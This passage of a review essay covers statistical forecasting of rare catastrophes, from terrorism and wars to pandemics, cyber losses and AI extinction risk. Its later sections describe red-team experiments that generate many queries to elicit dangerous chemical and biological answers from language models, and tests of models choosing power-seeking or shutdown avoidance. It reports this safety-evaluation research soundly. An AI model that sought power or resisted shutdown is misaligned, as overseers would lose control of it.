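3. Calculate the chance that at least one attack in the tail kills 2,749 people or more. If F is the chance that a single attack in the tail kills fewer, and the sample has k attacks in the tail, this is 1 − F^(k + 1). The extra attack stands for the one they removed.

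The average of the 10,000 results is the estimate.

A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. Above 10 deaths, the attacks fit a power law with a density exponent of 2.4, so the tail exponent α is 1.4. An attack that kills at least 10 people then has a chance of (10/2,749)^1.4, or about 1 in 2,600, of being at least as deadly as 9/11. There were 994 such attacks, so the chance that at least one would be that deadly is about 32%.

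| Tail model | Threshold | Chance of at least one attack the size of 9/11, 1968–2007 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | estimated for each sample | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law | 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 10 deaths | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 10 deaths | 11% | 6–17% |

A stretched exponential falls off faster than any power law but more slowly than an exponential. Since all four estimates are well above 1%, Clauset and Woodard conclude that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier. Newman's formula for the largest member of a class supports their conclusion. It gives a typical toll of about 1,400 deaths for the deadliest of 994 attacks, and 9/11 was only about twice as deadly.

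The estimate also depends on the data. It is 53%, with a 90% range of 12% to 85%, when based on a second database, which defines terrorism more broadly. For attacks in developed countries, it is 3% with the algorithm's threshold and 23% with a threshold of 10 deaths.

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another such attack between 2012 and 2021. They put it at 4–12% if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% if there were 2,000, and 64–94% if there were 10,000. The forecast therefore depends more on the number of attacks than on the tail model, and that number is hard to predict. It rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share of attacks that killed at least 10 people stayed at about 8%.

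### Objections to the terrorism estimate

The journal printed six comments alongside the study, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. The most damaging was by Reich and Porter (2013), who fitted the generalised Pareto distribution, again without 9/11, and raised the threshold.

| Threshold | Attacks above it | Shape ξ | Chance of an attack the size of 9/11 |
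|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 853 | 0.56 | 9% |
| 50 deaths | 102 | 0.34 | 1% |
| 100 deaths | 33 | −0.03 | about 0 |

They doubt that 853 attacks are comparable to 9/11. Similarly, thunderstorms produce most rainfall in the southern United States, but tropical storms produce the extremes, so thunderstorm data are a poor guide to the worst floods.

An α of 1.4 corresponds to a ξ of 0.71. With 33 cases, the standard error would be about 0.3, so the estimate of −0.03 is about two and a half standard errors below 0.71, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance alone. But removing the largest case from a heavy-tailed sample makes the tail look thinner, which accounts for part of the gap. The attack is also evidence about the tail, because it is 30 times more likely under a model that gave it a 30% chance than under one that gave it 1%.

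Mohler (2013) found a weakness in how the algorithm chooses the threshold. The algorithm minimises the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which stays small for the largest attacks even when the fit is bad, because the observed and predicted shares of attacks that large are both close to zero. When Mohler fitted a separate power law to bombings that killed at least 80 people, the estimated chance of a bombing the size of 9/11 fell from 37% to about 4%. Mohler also notes that the original power law gives a 1% chance that the deadliest attack of the period would kill more than 37,000 people, a death toll that is hard to imagine with knives or guns.

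The published ranges may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the algorithm on simulated data in six settings. In two of them, the 90% ranges contained the true probability only 64% and 71% of the time.

Other commenters questioned whether the future will resemble the past. Gill (2013) argues that the data mix several eras of terrorism and leave out plots that the attackers cancelled or the authorities foiled. Schoenberg (2013) expects attacks to cluster as earthquakes do, and adds that people may change their behaviour in response to a forecast. White (2013) gives the example of assassinations of American presidents. A forecaster in 1864 who relied on past frequency would have expected none over the next 40 years, but there were three. By White's calculation, a forecaster using the same method in 1902 would have expected five more in the 20th century, but there was one.

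Clauset and Woodard's *Rejoinder* (2013) defends the power law as the only tail model for which researchers had proposed a mechanism. In one such mechanism, the potential death toll grows exponentially as the plotters prepare, but so does the risk that the authorities will stop them. Clauset and Woodard also warn that flexible models such as the generalised Pareto can overfit when a high threshold leaves few cases, and concede that statisticians have no settled way to choose the threshold. The mechanism is a good reason to expect a power law over some range of death tolls, but it does not settle where that range ends, which also depends on the available weapons and targets.

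### Is the long peace evidence of change?

No war since 1945 has come close to the 16.6 million battle deaths of the Second World War. Some scholars, including Steven Pinker, see this "long peace" as part of a lasting decline in violence, while others think it could easily be luck.

Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, report an earlier fit to the sizes of the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Wars with more than 7,061 battle deaths follow a power law with an α of 0.53 ± 0.07. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) describes the record as agreeing remarkably well with a simple model by Lewis Fry Richardson, which assumes that neither the rate of new wars nor the distribution of their sizes changes over time.

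These figures allow a rough test of the long peace. About half of the 95 wars were above the threshold, and an α of 0.53 gives each of those a 1 in 61 chance of being as deadly as the Second World War. Such a war would occur about once every 220 years. Even if the risk of war did not change in 1945, there was about a 70% chance of eighty years without a war that deadly.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a much longer record of 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, each of which killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. They found no trend over the last 500 years, for which the data are most reliable. Large wars seemed to occur at random and at a constant rate.

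Cirillo and Taleb's older data are rough. The figure of 13 million deaths for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China could be ten times too high. Historians also tend to combine many separate wars under one name, such as the Mongol invasions, which makes early wars look larger. Pinker's measure, deaths relative to world population, has the same effect, but Cirillo and Taleb found no statistically reliable decline by that measure either. In a passage of Petropoulos and colleagues that also cites Clauset's 2018 work, Cirillo concludes that a few decades of relative peace have no statistical significance.

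If the risk of a war as deadly as the Second World War had halved in 1945, the chance of eighty years without one would have been about 83%, compared with 70% with no change in risk. The long peace is therefore almost no evidence for or against a safer world. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* adds that opposing trends could hide a real change. The record of large wars is too short to show whether nuclear weapons or trade made them less likely, so anyone who believes they did has to argue from the mechanism.

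Clauset, Walter and colleagues measured how deaths changed from one year to the next within each war from 1946 to 2008. A civil war was about as likely to become ten times deadlier as ten times less deadly, but the largest civil wars tended to de-escalate. Wars between states showed no such tendency, although the data covered only 18 that lasted more than a year. A model that multiplied deaths by a random factor each year reproduced the sizes of both kinds of war, after the researchers increased the intensity of fighting for wars between states. Models without escalation produced too few large wars. These results are a reason to expect the tail for wars between states to continue beyond the size of the Second World War, and the tail for civil wars to fall off sooner.

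### Pandemics and the cap on deaths

Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. Above 200,000 deaths, the estimated tail shape ξ is 1.62, so the tail exponent α is about 0.62 and the mean appears to be infinite. However, this estimate uses only 25 epidemics and has a standard error of 0.52, and a ξ two standard errors lower would make the mean finite.

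In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) applies the earlier point about growth rates to epidemics, arguing that a thin-tailed growth rate is enough to produce a heavy tail.

No pandemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb developed a method for such capped quantities in their work on wars. Let Y be the number of deaths, L the smallest number considered, and H the world population, 7.7 billion in 2020. They convert each death toll into

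Z = L − H · ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

Z is almost the same as the death toll Y when Y is far below the world's population H, and grows without limit as Y approaches H. The Black Death's 137.5 million deaths become 138.7 million, while the death of half the world's population becomes 5.3 billion and the death of 99% becomes about 35 billion. Cirillo and Taleb fit the generalised Pareto distribution to Z, then convert the result back to find the mean of Y. They call this the shadow mean because it depends on events too rare to appear in the data.

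The reported shadow mean for pandemics with more than 200,000 deaths is 20.1 million, compared with an average of 13.9 million in the record. The 20.1 million seems too low because it uses a scale parameter fitted to all 72 epidemics. With the parameter for the 25 large ones, the same formula gives about 57 million. Almost 90% of that 57 million comes from pandemics deadlier than the Black Death, the worst on record. If no pandemic could kill more than a tenth of humanity, the mean would be about 23 million. The shadow mean therefore depends mostly on the assumed tail and cap.

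Cirillo and Taleb checked whether errors in the historical figures could explain the heavy tail. They randomly changed every death toll by up to 20%, and separately removed up to seven epidemics at a time. ξ stayed above 1 in both tests. These tests cannot detect a wrong choice of distribution or an event still under way. The list includes only 133,500 deaths from COVID-19, the toll in April 2020, but the total later reached millions.

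Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a lognormal explains Cirillo and Taleb's epidemic data equally well. Samples simulated from it looked just like the real record in all of their main tests. The lognormal fits significantly better than a power law unless the analyst keeps only the 21 epidemics with more than 350,000 deaths. The estimate of α also rises with the threshold, as it would for a lognormal.

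Corral's lognormal has a finite mean, but it is so wide that it differs little in practice from Cirillo and Taleb's power law. With deaths capped at the world population, the lognormal implies an average of about 14 million deaths for epidemics that kill more than 1,000 people, and the power law implies about 20 million. The 72 epidemics on record average 4.9 million deaths, so a planner who relied on that average would underestimate the expected toll under either model.

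### Cyber losses

The record of cyber catastrophes is much shorter. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) starts from Tom Johansmeyer's list of 24 events over 30 years that each cost at least $800 million. Only six happened in the last decade, which is too few to fit a tail.

The researchers therefore turned to smaller events, assuming that these come from the same distribution as larger ones. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and group those with a common cause, which produced more than 150 events with at least two victims each. Because insurance payments do not show the full loss, they measured an event's size by the number of organisations that made a claim, adjusted for the number of claims in the data from each year.

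The density exponent is 1.74, so α is 0.74, and an event ten times larger is 5.5 times less likely. The study gives a range of five to seven times, which corresponds to an α of about 0.7 to 0.85. The data pass the test for a power law but do not rule out a lognormal.

The largest event was the breach of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times larger, costing $100 billion to $250 billion, occurs about once every 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. They consider this risk manageable for insurers because five natural disasters in the last 20 years each cost more than $100 billion.

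The 206-year figure averages the return periods from 10,000 resampled data sets, so a few thin-tailed samples raise it a great deal. Averaging the yearly probabilities instead would give more weight to the heavy-tailed samples. An α of 0.74, with their estimate of one event the size of MOVEit every 4.2 years, gives a return period of about 127 years.

The exponent for dollar losses may also differ from the exponent for victims. If losses are proportional to the number of victims raised to the power b, the α for losses is 0.74/b. Henderson and colleagues cite research in which the loss per record falls as data breaches get larger, which suggests that b could be below 1. If b were 0.7, the α for losses would be about 1.06 and the mean loss would be finite.

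If α is 0.74 for losses, the mean loss is infinite unless something caps the size of events. Events ten times larger are only 5.5 times rarer, so each tenfold step up in size adds 1.8 times as much to the expected loss as the step before. If an event costing at least $2 billion occurs every 4.2 years, the expected loss from such events is about $3 billion a year when no event can cost more than $200 billion, and about $7 billion a year when the limit is $2 trillion. Policy limits can cap an insurer's losses, but not the damage to the economy.

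### Beyond the largest event on record

Extrapolation assumes that the process that produced the recorded events also produces larger ones. Reich and Porter quote a warning that such extrapolation "requires an act of faith" in the model.

A forecaster can test a tail on events that were not used to fit it. The terrorism tail does fairly well on this test. Clauset and Woodard fitted it using only attacks before 1998, most of them international, and estimated a 48% chance of an attack the size of 9/11 over the full period.

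The cyber tail matches the historical record less well. It implies one event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years, but if MOVEit cost $1 billion, Johansmeyer's list contains nine such events in 28 years. Henderson and colleagues respond that most of the losses came before 2005, and that only one event since then was ten times as costly as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which was the most expensive of the recent events at $1.7 billion. But if the process changed that much around 2005, five years of claims only weakly support a forecast about the next two centuries.

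Knowing how events grow can help forecasters judge where a tail is likely to depart from a power law. During the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, companies that had heard about it switched off their computers to avoid infection. If an attack spreads slowly enough for people to react this way, very large losses would be rarer than a power law predicts.

How far an estimate extrapolates also matters. The terrorism estimate extrapolates to about five times the death toll of the next deadliest attack, and the cyber estimate to 100 times the largest event in its data. A forecaster of AI catastrophe might want to extend the terrorism tail to human extinction, which would mean extrapolating to about three million times the death toll of 9/11.

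## Estimates of AI catastrophe from reference classes

No AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale of a major war or pandemic, so forecasters have to take base rates for one from other kinds of event. In the most extensive attempt, *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected dozens of frequencies to estimate the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) more capable than people will cause human extinction. The estimates of the chance by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the frequencies are combined. Freitas-Groff offers these figures as a starting point to be adjusted using other evidence.

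### Five classes for extinction

The table shows the chance of extinction within fifty years that each class implies.

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff counts | Highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New dominant species | Share of other species that die out after a more capable one arrives | 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Past inventions | Extinctions per invention that looked threatening | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
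| Product defects | Share of products with a serious or deadly defect | 59% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI incidents | Deaths linked to existing AI systems, extrapolated to eight billion | 0.5% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimates for asteroids, supernovas, bioweapons and others | 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| All classes, weighted | | | 3.8% | 0.03% |

The highest figures come from the arrival of humans. About half of all species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths) died out soon afterwards. Freitas-Groff then widens the class to other intelligent species, which have not caused mass extinctions. Dividing the 50% by the eight species of great ape gives 6%, and dividing it by about 450 species of primate gives 0.1%. The class of humans alone seems more relevant, because AI that surpassed people would have more in common with humans than with other primates. But that class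 has only one member, so all the lost megafauna count as a single trial. Losses were also higher in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly (62% to 80%), than in Africa and Eurasia (11% to 26%).

For past inventions, Freitas-Groff uses the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5). After N threatening inventions without an extinction, it gives a 1/(2N + 2) chance that the next one causes extinction, so the estimate depends only on how many past inventions looked threatening. A list of about 80 gives 0.6%, grouping them into nine categories gives 5%, and a different count of about seven gives 6.3%. Laplace's rule would nearly double each figure. Freitas-Groff suggests treating these estimates as upper limits, since they start from a 50% chance and ignore everything else known about human survival.

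The reference class of known extinction threats gives the lowest estimates. The highest of these, for bioterrorism, itself comes from extending a power law to eight billion deaths. Freitas-Groff expects this class to understate the risk from AI, because a system that pursues goals could be better at killing everyone than an asteroid or a volcano.

The estimates for product defects range from about 1 in 5 billion, for the chance of dying from a defect in meat, to about 59%, for the share of car models that have a recall within fifty years. The gap comes almost entirely from different definitions of a catastrophic defect.

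Freitas-Groff also used reference classes to estimate the share of resources now available to humans that AI would control, and got between 5% and 60%. These figures are higher than those for extinction because inventions have transformed the world several times but have never ended humanity. AI control of these resources would not necessarily be a catastrophe, since it could leave people better off.

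### Averaging classes that disagree

Freitas-Groff's overall estimate is 3.8% with an arithmetic mean and 0.03% with a geometric mean, a difference of more than a hundredfold. The arithmetic mean adds up the weighted probabilities, so the highest ones dominate it. The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the odds, so one very low estimate can lower it greatly.

Suppose the estimate from a reference class with a fifth of the weight falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion. The arithmetic mean falls by 0.02 percentage points, while the geometric mean falls by a factor of about 16. An estimate of zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next-lowest estimate. Because of this replacement, the geometric mean for AI incidents is higher than the arithmetic mean, which includes the zeros.

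If the classes are rival hypotheses about how dangerous AI is, and each weight is the chance that a hypothesis is right, the overall probability is the weighted arithmetic mean. A forecaster who is unsure about the tail exponent α averages the implied chances for the same reason. A geometric mean makes more sense if the classes are noisy measurements of one underlying risk. Mammoths and car recalls do not look like repeated measurements of the same thing, so the arithmetic mean seems the better choice here. The result still depends on the weights. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species class, which also has the highest mean, so someone who found that comparison unconvincing would get a much lower figure.

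### Extrapolating from AI incidents

Only one of the five classes uses data on harm from AI. Freitas-Groff took reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI systems, and fitted several distributions to the number of people killed. Too few incidents were labeled "critical", so the fit used the broader category "severe". Freitas-Groff then extended each distribution to eight billion deaths.

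The normal and lognormal distributions gave an annual chance of zero. The power laws gave between 2 and 10 in 100,000 a year, or about 0.1% to 0.5% over fifty years, depending on whether the count included indirect deaths and victims of repression. None of the distributions passed a test of fit, and Freitas-Groff calls the estimates "very tenuous". The estimates are also inconsistent with one another, since the chance for a single year is higher than the chance for all AI companies since 1982.

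The estimated risk therefore comes entirely from the choice of a power law, and the exponent of that power law is almost unknown. Suppose ten fatal incidents fit a power law that starts at one death and has an exponent α of 0.7. A fatal incident then has a 1 in 9 million chance of killing eight billion people. The standard error of α is about 0.22, and the chance is 1 in 55,000 if α is lower by that much or 1 in 1.3 billion if it is higher by that much.

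The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. It is ten to a hundred times higher if every company, patent or publication adds an independent risk. Freitas-Groff considers independence unrealistic, and many AI products do run on the same few models.

### Extinction and smaller disasters

A power law ties the chance of extinction to the chance of smaller disasters, which provides a way to check a forecast. In one online exchange, a forecaster gave a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within about ten years and a 30% chance that it would soon cause extinction, or 6% overall. A critic compared this with a power law with an α of 1.6, which the critic described as the average for deaths in wars. Under that tail, disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity are 10^1.6, or about 40, times as likely as disasters that kill everyone. The chance that at least a tenth die would be

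0.06 × 10^1.6 = 2.39

or 239%, which is impossible.

The impossibility disappears if the exponent α is below about 1.22. The α of 0.53 that Clauset and colleagues report for wars implies a 20% chance, and Newman's 0.8 implies 38%. The critic may have mistaken a density exponent for α, since 1.6 lies between the density exponents that correspond to those two estimates. If so, α is 0.6 and the implied chance is 24%.

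The forecast does not fit a power law. The forecaster put the chance of extinction by AI at 6%, and the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity at roughly 1 in 1,000. Under a power law with an α of 0.6, a 6% chance of extinction would imply an 18% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone. Either 6% is too high, or extinction by AI does not follow the same distribution as ordinary accidents.

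The critic thought 6% was far too high, and put the chance over ten years below one in a million. Real tails tend to thin out as losses approach the whole population, so in the critic's view even a power law would overestimate the chance of extinction. The critic had also fitted a power law to public forecasts of smaller AI catastrophes and got a 0.004% chance of extinction from an AI malfunction before 2100.

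The forecaster replied that superintelligent AI would probably kill either everyone or nobody. Disasters would then come from two separate processes, as rain comes from thunderstorms and tropical storms in Reich and Porter's comparison. A record of ordinary accidents would therefore provide little information about extinction.

If extinction belongs to the accident tail and α is 0.6, there should be about 60 AI disasters that kill at least eight million people for every one that kills everyone, so many years without such disasters would be reassuring. If extinction has a separate cause, those years would be much weaker evidence of safety. A separate cause removes the contradiction in the forecast, but the frequency of past disasters then cannot support the 6%, which would have to rest on an argument about AI itself.

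People who favour the accident tail should still allow for being wrong. Someone who gives 99% weight to a model with a 0.004% chance of extinction and 1% to a model with a 6% chance should put the overall chance at 0.064%. That is 16 times the favoured model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the model given 1% weight.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives a mathematical model of a separate possible process, in which some property of an AI system, such as its computing power or the strength of an attack on it, varies at random. The system can do damage, possibly a great deal, only when this property exceeds a critical level and the system jumps to a new state. Perrier argues that keeping the property below that level limits the chance of extreme damage, which follows directly from how the model is set up.

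Perrier also argues that the damage will have a power law tail, but a threshold alone does not guarantee one. In the main example, the size of the jump is proportional to the square root of the distance past the threshold. If damage is the square of the jump, one of the cases Perrier suggests, then damage is proportional to that distance and has a heavy tail only if the distance does. A threshold could create a power law by itself if damage became unlimited just past it, but then the smallest crossings would do the most damage, which seems unlikely for AI. The model includes no data, so a forecaster would still need evidence of how the property varies.

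### Whether any reference class fits

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that extinction by AI has no suitable reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that how well a reference class fits is a matter of degree. A car insurer's estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past data it uses, which is good enough for setting premiums. Political crises are harder to match to past events, and extinction by AI is harder still. The usual comparisons are animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but they argue that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

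Base rates are a better guide to asteroid impacts than to AI catastrophe. Scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts, know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, and can estimate the energy that would cause a global catastrophe. They also have physical grounds for extrapolating to impacts larger than those they have observed. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

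Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good track record cannot fill the gap, because scoring rules barely penalise people who overestimate rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to identify the better forecaster reliably with a common scoring rule. This exaggerates the problem, because it assumes that the two answer different questions and that few of the questions concern rare events. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, about 1,100 questions would be enough. But no one could collect 1,100 resolved questions that resemble extinction by AI, so the objection still holds for forecasts of extinction.

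Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities help people communicate their expectations more precisely and reason about events that lack a clear reference class. Hickman works for Metaculus, which publishes such forecasts. Other critics point out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also impossible to show that policies against it are unnecessary.

A related complaint is that each side will pick the reference class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that comparing the classes still shows what a high or low estimate depends on. High estimates mostly treat AI like the arrival of humans, and very low ones treat it like an asteroid or a supernova. The comparison is therefore worth making, but it does not make the resulting number reliable. The ends of Freitas-Groff's range differ by a factor of about 1,700, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a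 government could not justify a costly rule by citing one figure from it.

### The losses insurers can measure

Insurers also need base rates for AI losses far smaller than extinction, and even these are hard to find. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They warn that the data are too noisy for firm conclusions. Trout works for a company that specialises in insuring AI, and so has an interest in the market's growth.

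Over a similar period, the largest losses seem to have grown. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and a court made the airline honour it. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements by Google's AI search feature had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families were also bringing wrongful death cases against AI companies. Trout and colleagues call these "signs of thickening tails".

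That phrase suggests a falling α, but record losses can also grow because incidents become more frequent or because AI is used for more valuable work. With a constant α of 1.5, four times as many incidents would raise the typical record about 2.5-fold. The rise from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is much larger, but it could reflect more valuable uses of AI, which would leave α unchanged if they multiplied every loss by the same factor. A handful of well-known cases are too few to distinguish these explanations, and an insurer would need the sizes of at least a few dozen large losses to estimate α even roughly.

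Those figures are not public. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no published record of how claims had developed for any insurance product that explicitly covers AI, and two of the main providers had sold such cover for less than two years. Public incident reports are a poor substitute because they rarely show what an incident cost and don't closely match what insurers cover. For example, seven insurance products cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but a comparison cited by Leung and colleagues found no cases of it among 3,054 reported incidents.

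More claims would not solve the problem if they all had the same cause. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so one fault could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. Leung and colleagues conclude that such a failure violates insurers' usual assumption that losses are independent and has no clear maximum cost.

Old insurance claims also quickly become less useful for forecasting as AI improves. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, or 64-fold in two years. They expect private insurers to cover almost none of the losses from disasters that cost more than $50 billion, and note that no institution can insure against extinction.

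For smaller losses, Trout and colleagues recommend setting insurance prices partly by testing AI systems directly. There is a precedent in nuclear insurance. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers were estimating accident risk accurately with very little loss data, which Trout and colleagues attribute partly to inspections and engineering staff. Tests of AI models would have to find failures that are very rare in any single use but likely to occur somewhere among billions of uses.

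## Experiments that forecast rare outputs of AI models

Unlike with wars or startups, researchers can generate new data on an AI model by sending it as many test queries as their budget allows. They can therefore use a small sample to forecast the worst result in a large one, then run the large sample to check the forecast.

These forecasts matter because models get far more use than testing. According to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors*, an evaluation might cover thousands of examples, while a deployed model might process billions of queries a day. Suppose a developer tests 3,000 queries and sees no harmful answer. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or a million failures in a billion queries. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, note that measuring a failure rate as low as 1 in 100,000 takes a prohibitive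 number of queries. By the same rule, showing that the rate is no higher than that would take about 300,000 queries with no failures.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model might refuse a request 999 times and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. For harmful answers, one query might have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and another 1 in a billion, but a test that records a single harmless answer to each would not distinguish them.

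Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p but has no upper limit. They assume that the highest scores have the exponential tail of a Gumbel distribution, so the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as that score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

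If the line holds, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks toward zero by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the highest probability is typically 10^−6 among 100 queries and 10^−4 among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | Typical highest elicitation probability |
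|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who tested 1,000 of these queries once each would almost certainly see no failures. But a million queries would typically include one that causes a failure about once in 15 attempts.

The main experiment covered 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological materials. For each question, a language model wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the answer. Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by well over a hundredfold on average. But most of the probabilities were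 tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The bell curve's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. The difference was larger when they forecast how often a query's elicitation probability would exceed a fixed level, such as 50%. The line was off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the bell curve by 3.3 to 4. This supports the usual advice in extreme value theory to fit the tail separately from the ordinary cases.

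The main experiment measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling answers. A model could give the same information in other words, so this probability understates the risk. In a smaller test with 10,000 queries, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later query did.

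Jones and colleagues also found that the chance of at least one harmful answer among many queries could be high even when each query was unlikely to produce one.

The method also worked for some behaviour that nobody was trying to elicit. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions for roles such as sales or medical assistant, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The two methods did about equally well when the answers to ten questions were combined. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect how it behaves in open-ended tasks.

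The experiments extrapolated by a factor of about a thousand at most. Forecasting from a thousand test queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but checking this would require running the billion queries.

### Measuring the risk of each query

Ordinary sampling takes tens of thousands of answers to the same query to estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to do it with about 500. They adjust the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each of its harmful answers by how much less likely the original model was to write it. An answer that the original was a thousand times less likely to write counts as a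 thousandth of a failure.

The estimates agreed with those from 10 to 20 times as many ordinary samples. But they can be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces some kinds of harmful answer that the original gives. A commenter made a similar objection to *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, an online post that extrapolates from a model in which the failures are common. If that model always uses the same insult, the extrapolation will miss every other insult.

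Angell and colleagues also sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Depending on the model, the most likely answer was harmful for 0.3% to 17% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 18% to 99.5% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Another language model judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, it would report at least one harmful answer for 63% of the requests that had produced none.

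To forecast the worst of n new queries, Angell and colleagues use the share of test queries, F(τ), whose risk is no higher than a level τ. The worst of the n stays at or below τ only if all of them do, so

P(worst of n exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n

If 1 in 1,000 test queries has a risk above 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries does too.

Angell and colleagues tested the formula on 7,725 queries, 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. They calculated F from a random 30% of the queries and found that the formula closely matched the results for the other 70%. This was an easy test because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split would put rewordings of nearly every request in both groups. The formula also can't predict a risk higher than any in the test, because F is 1 above that level and the forecast is zero for any n. Forecasting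 higher risks requires a model of the tail, such as the line that Jones and colleagues fit. Angell and colleagues suggest that their own estimates could improve those forecasts.

### Failures of a kind the test missed

The line also fails if deployment includes a dangerous kind of query that the test did not. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of one prompt in every hundred million that makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, but ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred. Reich and Porter made the same objection to the terrorism forecasts.

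Schwarzer and Niekum trace the forecast's error to three sources. Random variation in the ten highest scores makes the forecast too high on average, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Curvature in the tail can make the forecast too high or too low. Missing a dangerous kind of query makes it too low.

They then tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest chance that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Real prompts are more varied than queries written by one language model, so this result is a reason to doubt that the accuracy Jones and colleagues reported would carry over to ordinary use.

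Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast the highest risks in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, so they block adjustments meant to raise a query's risk. When they left out this safeguard in one experiment, the highest chance of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%.

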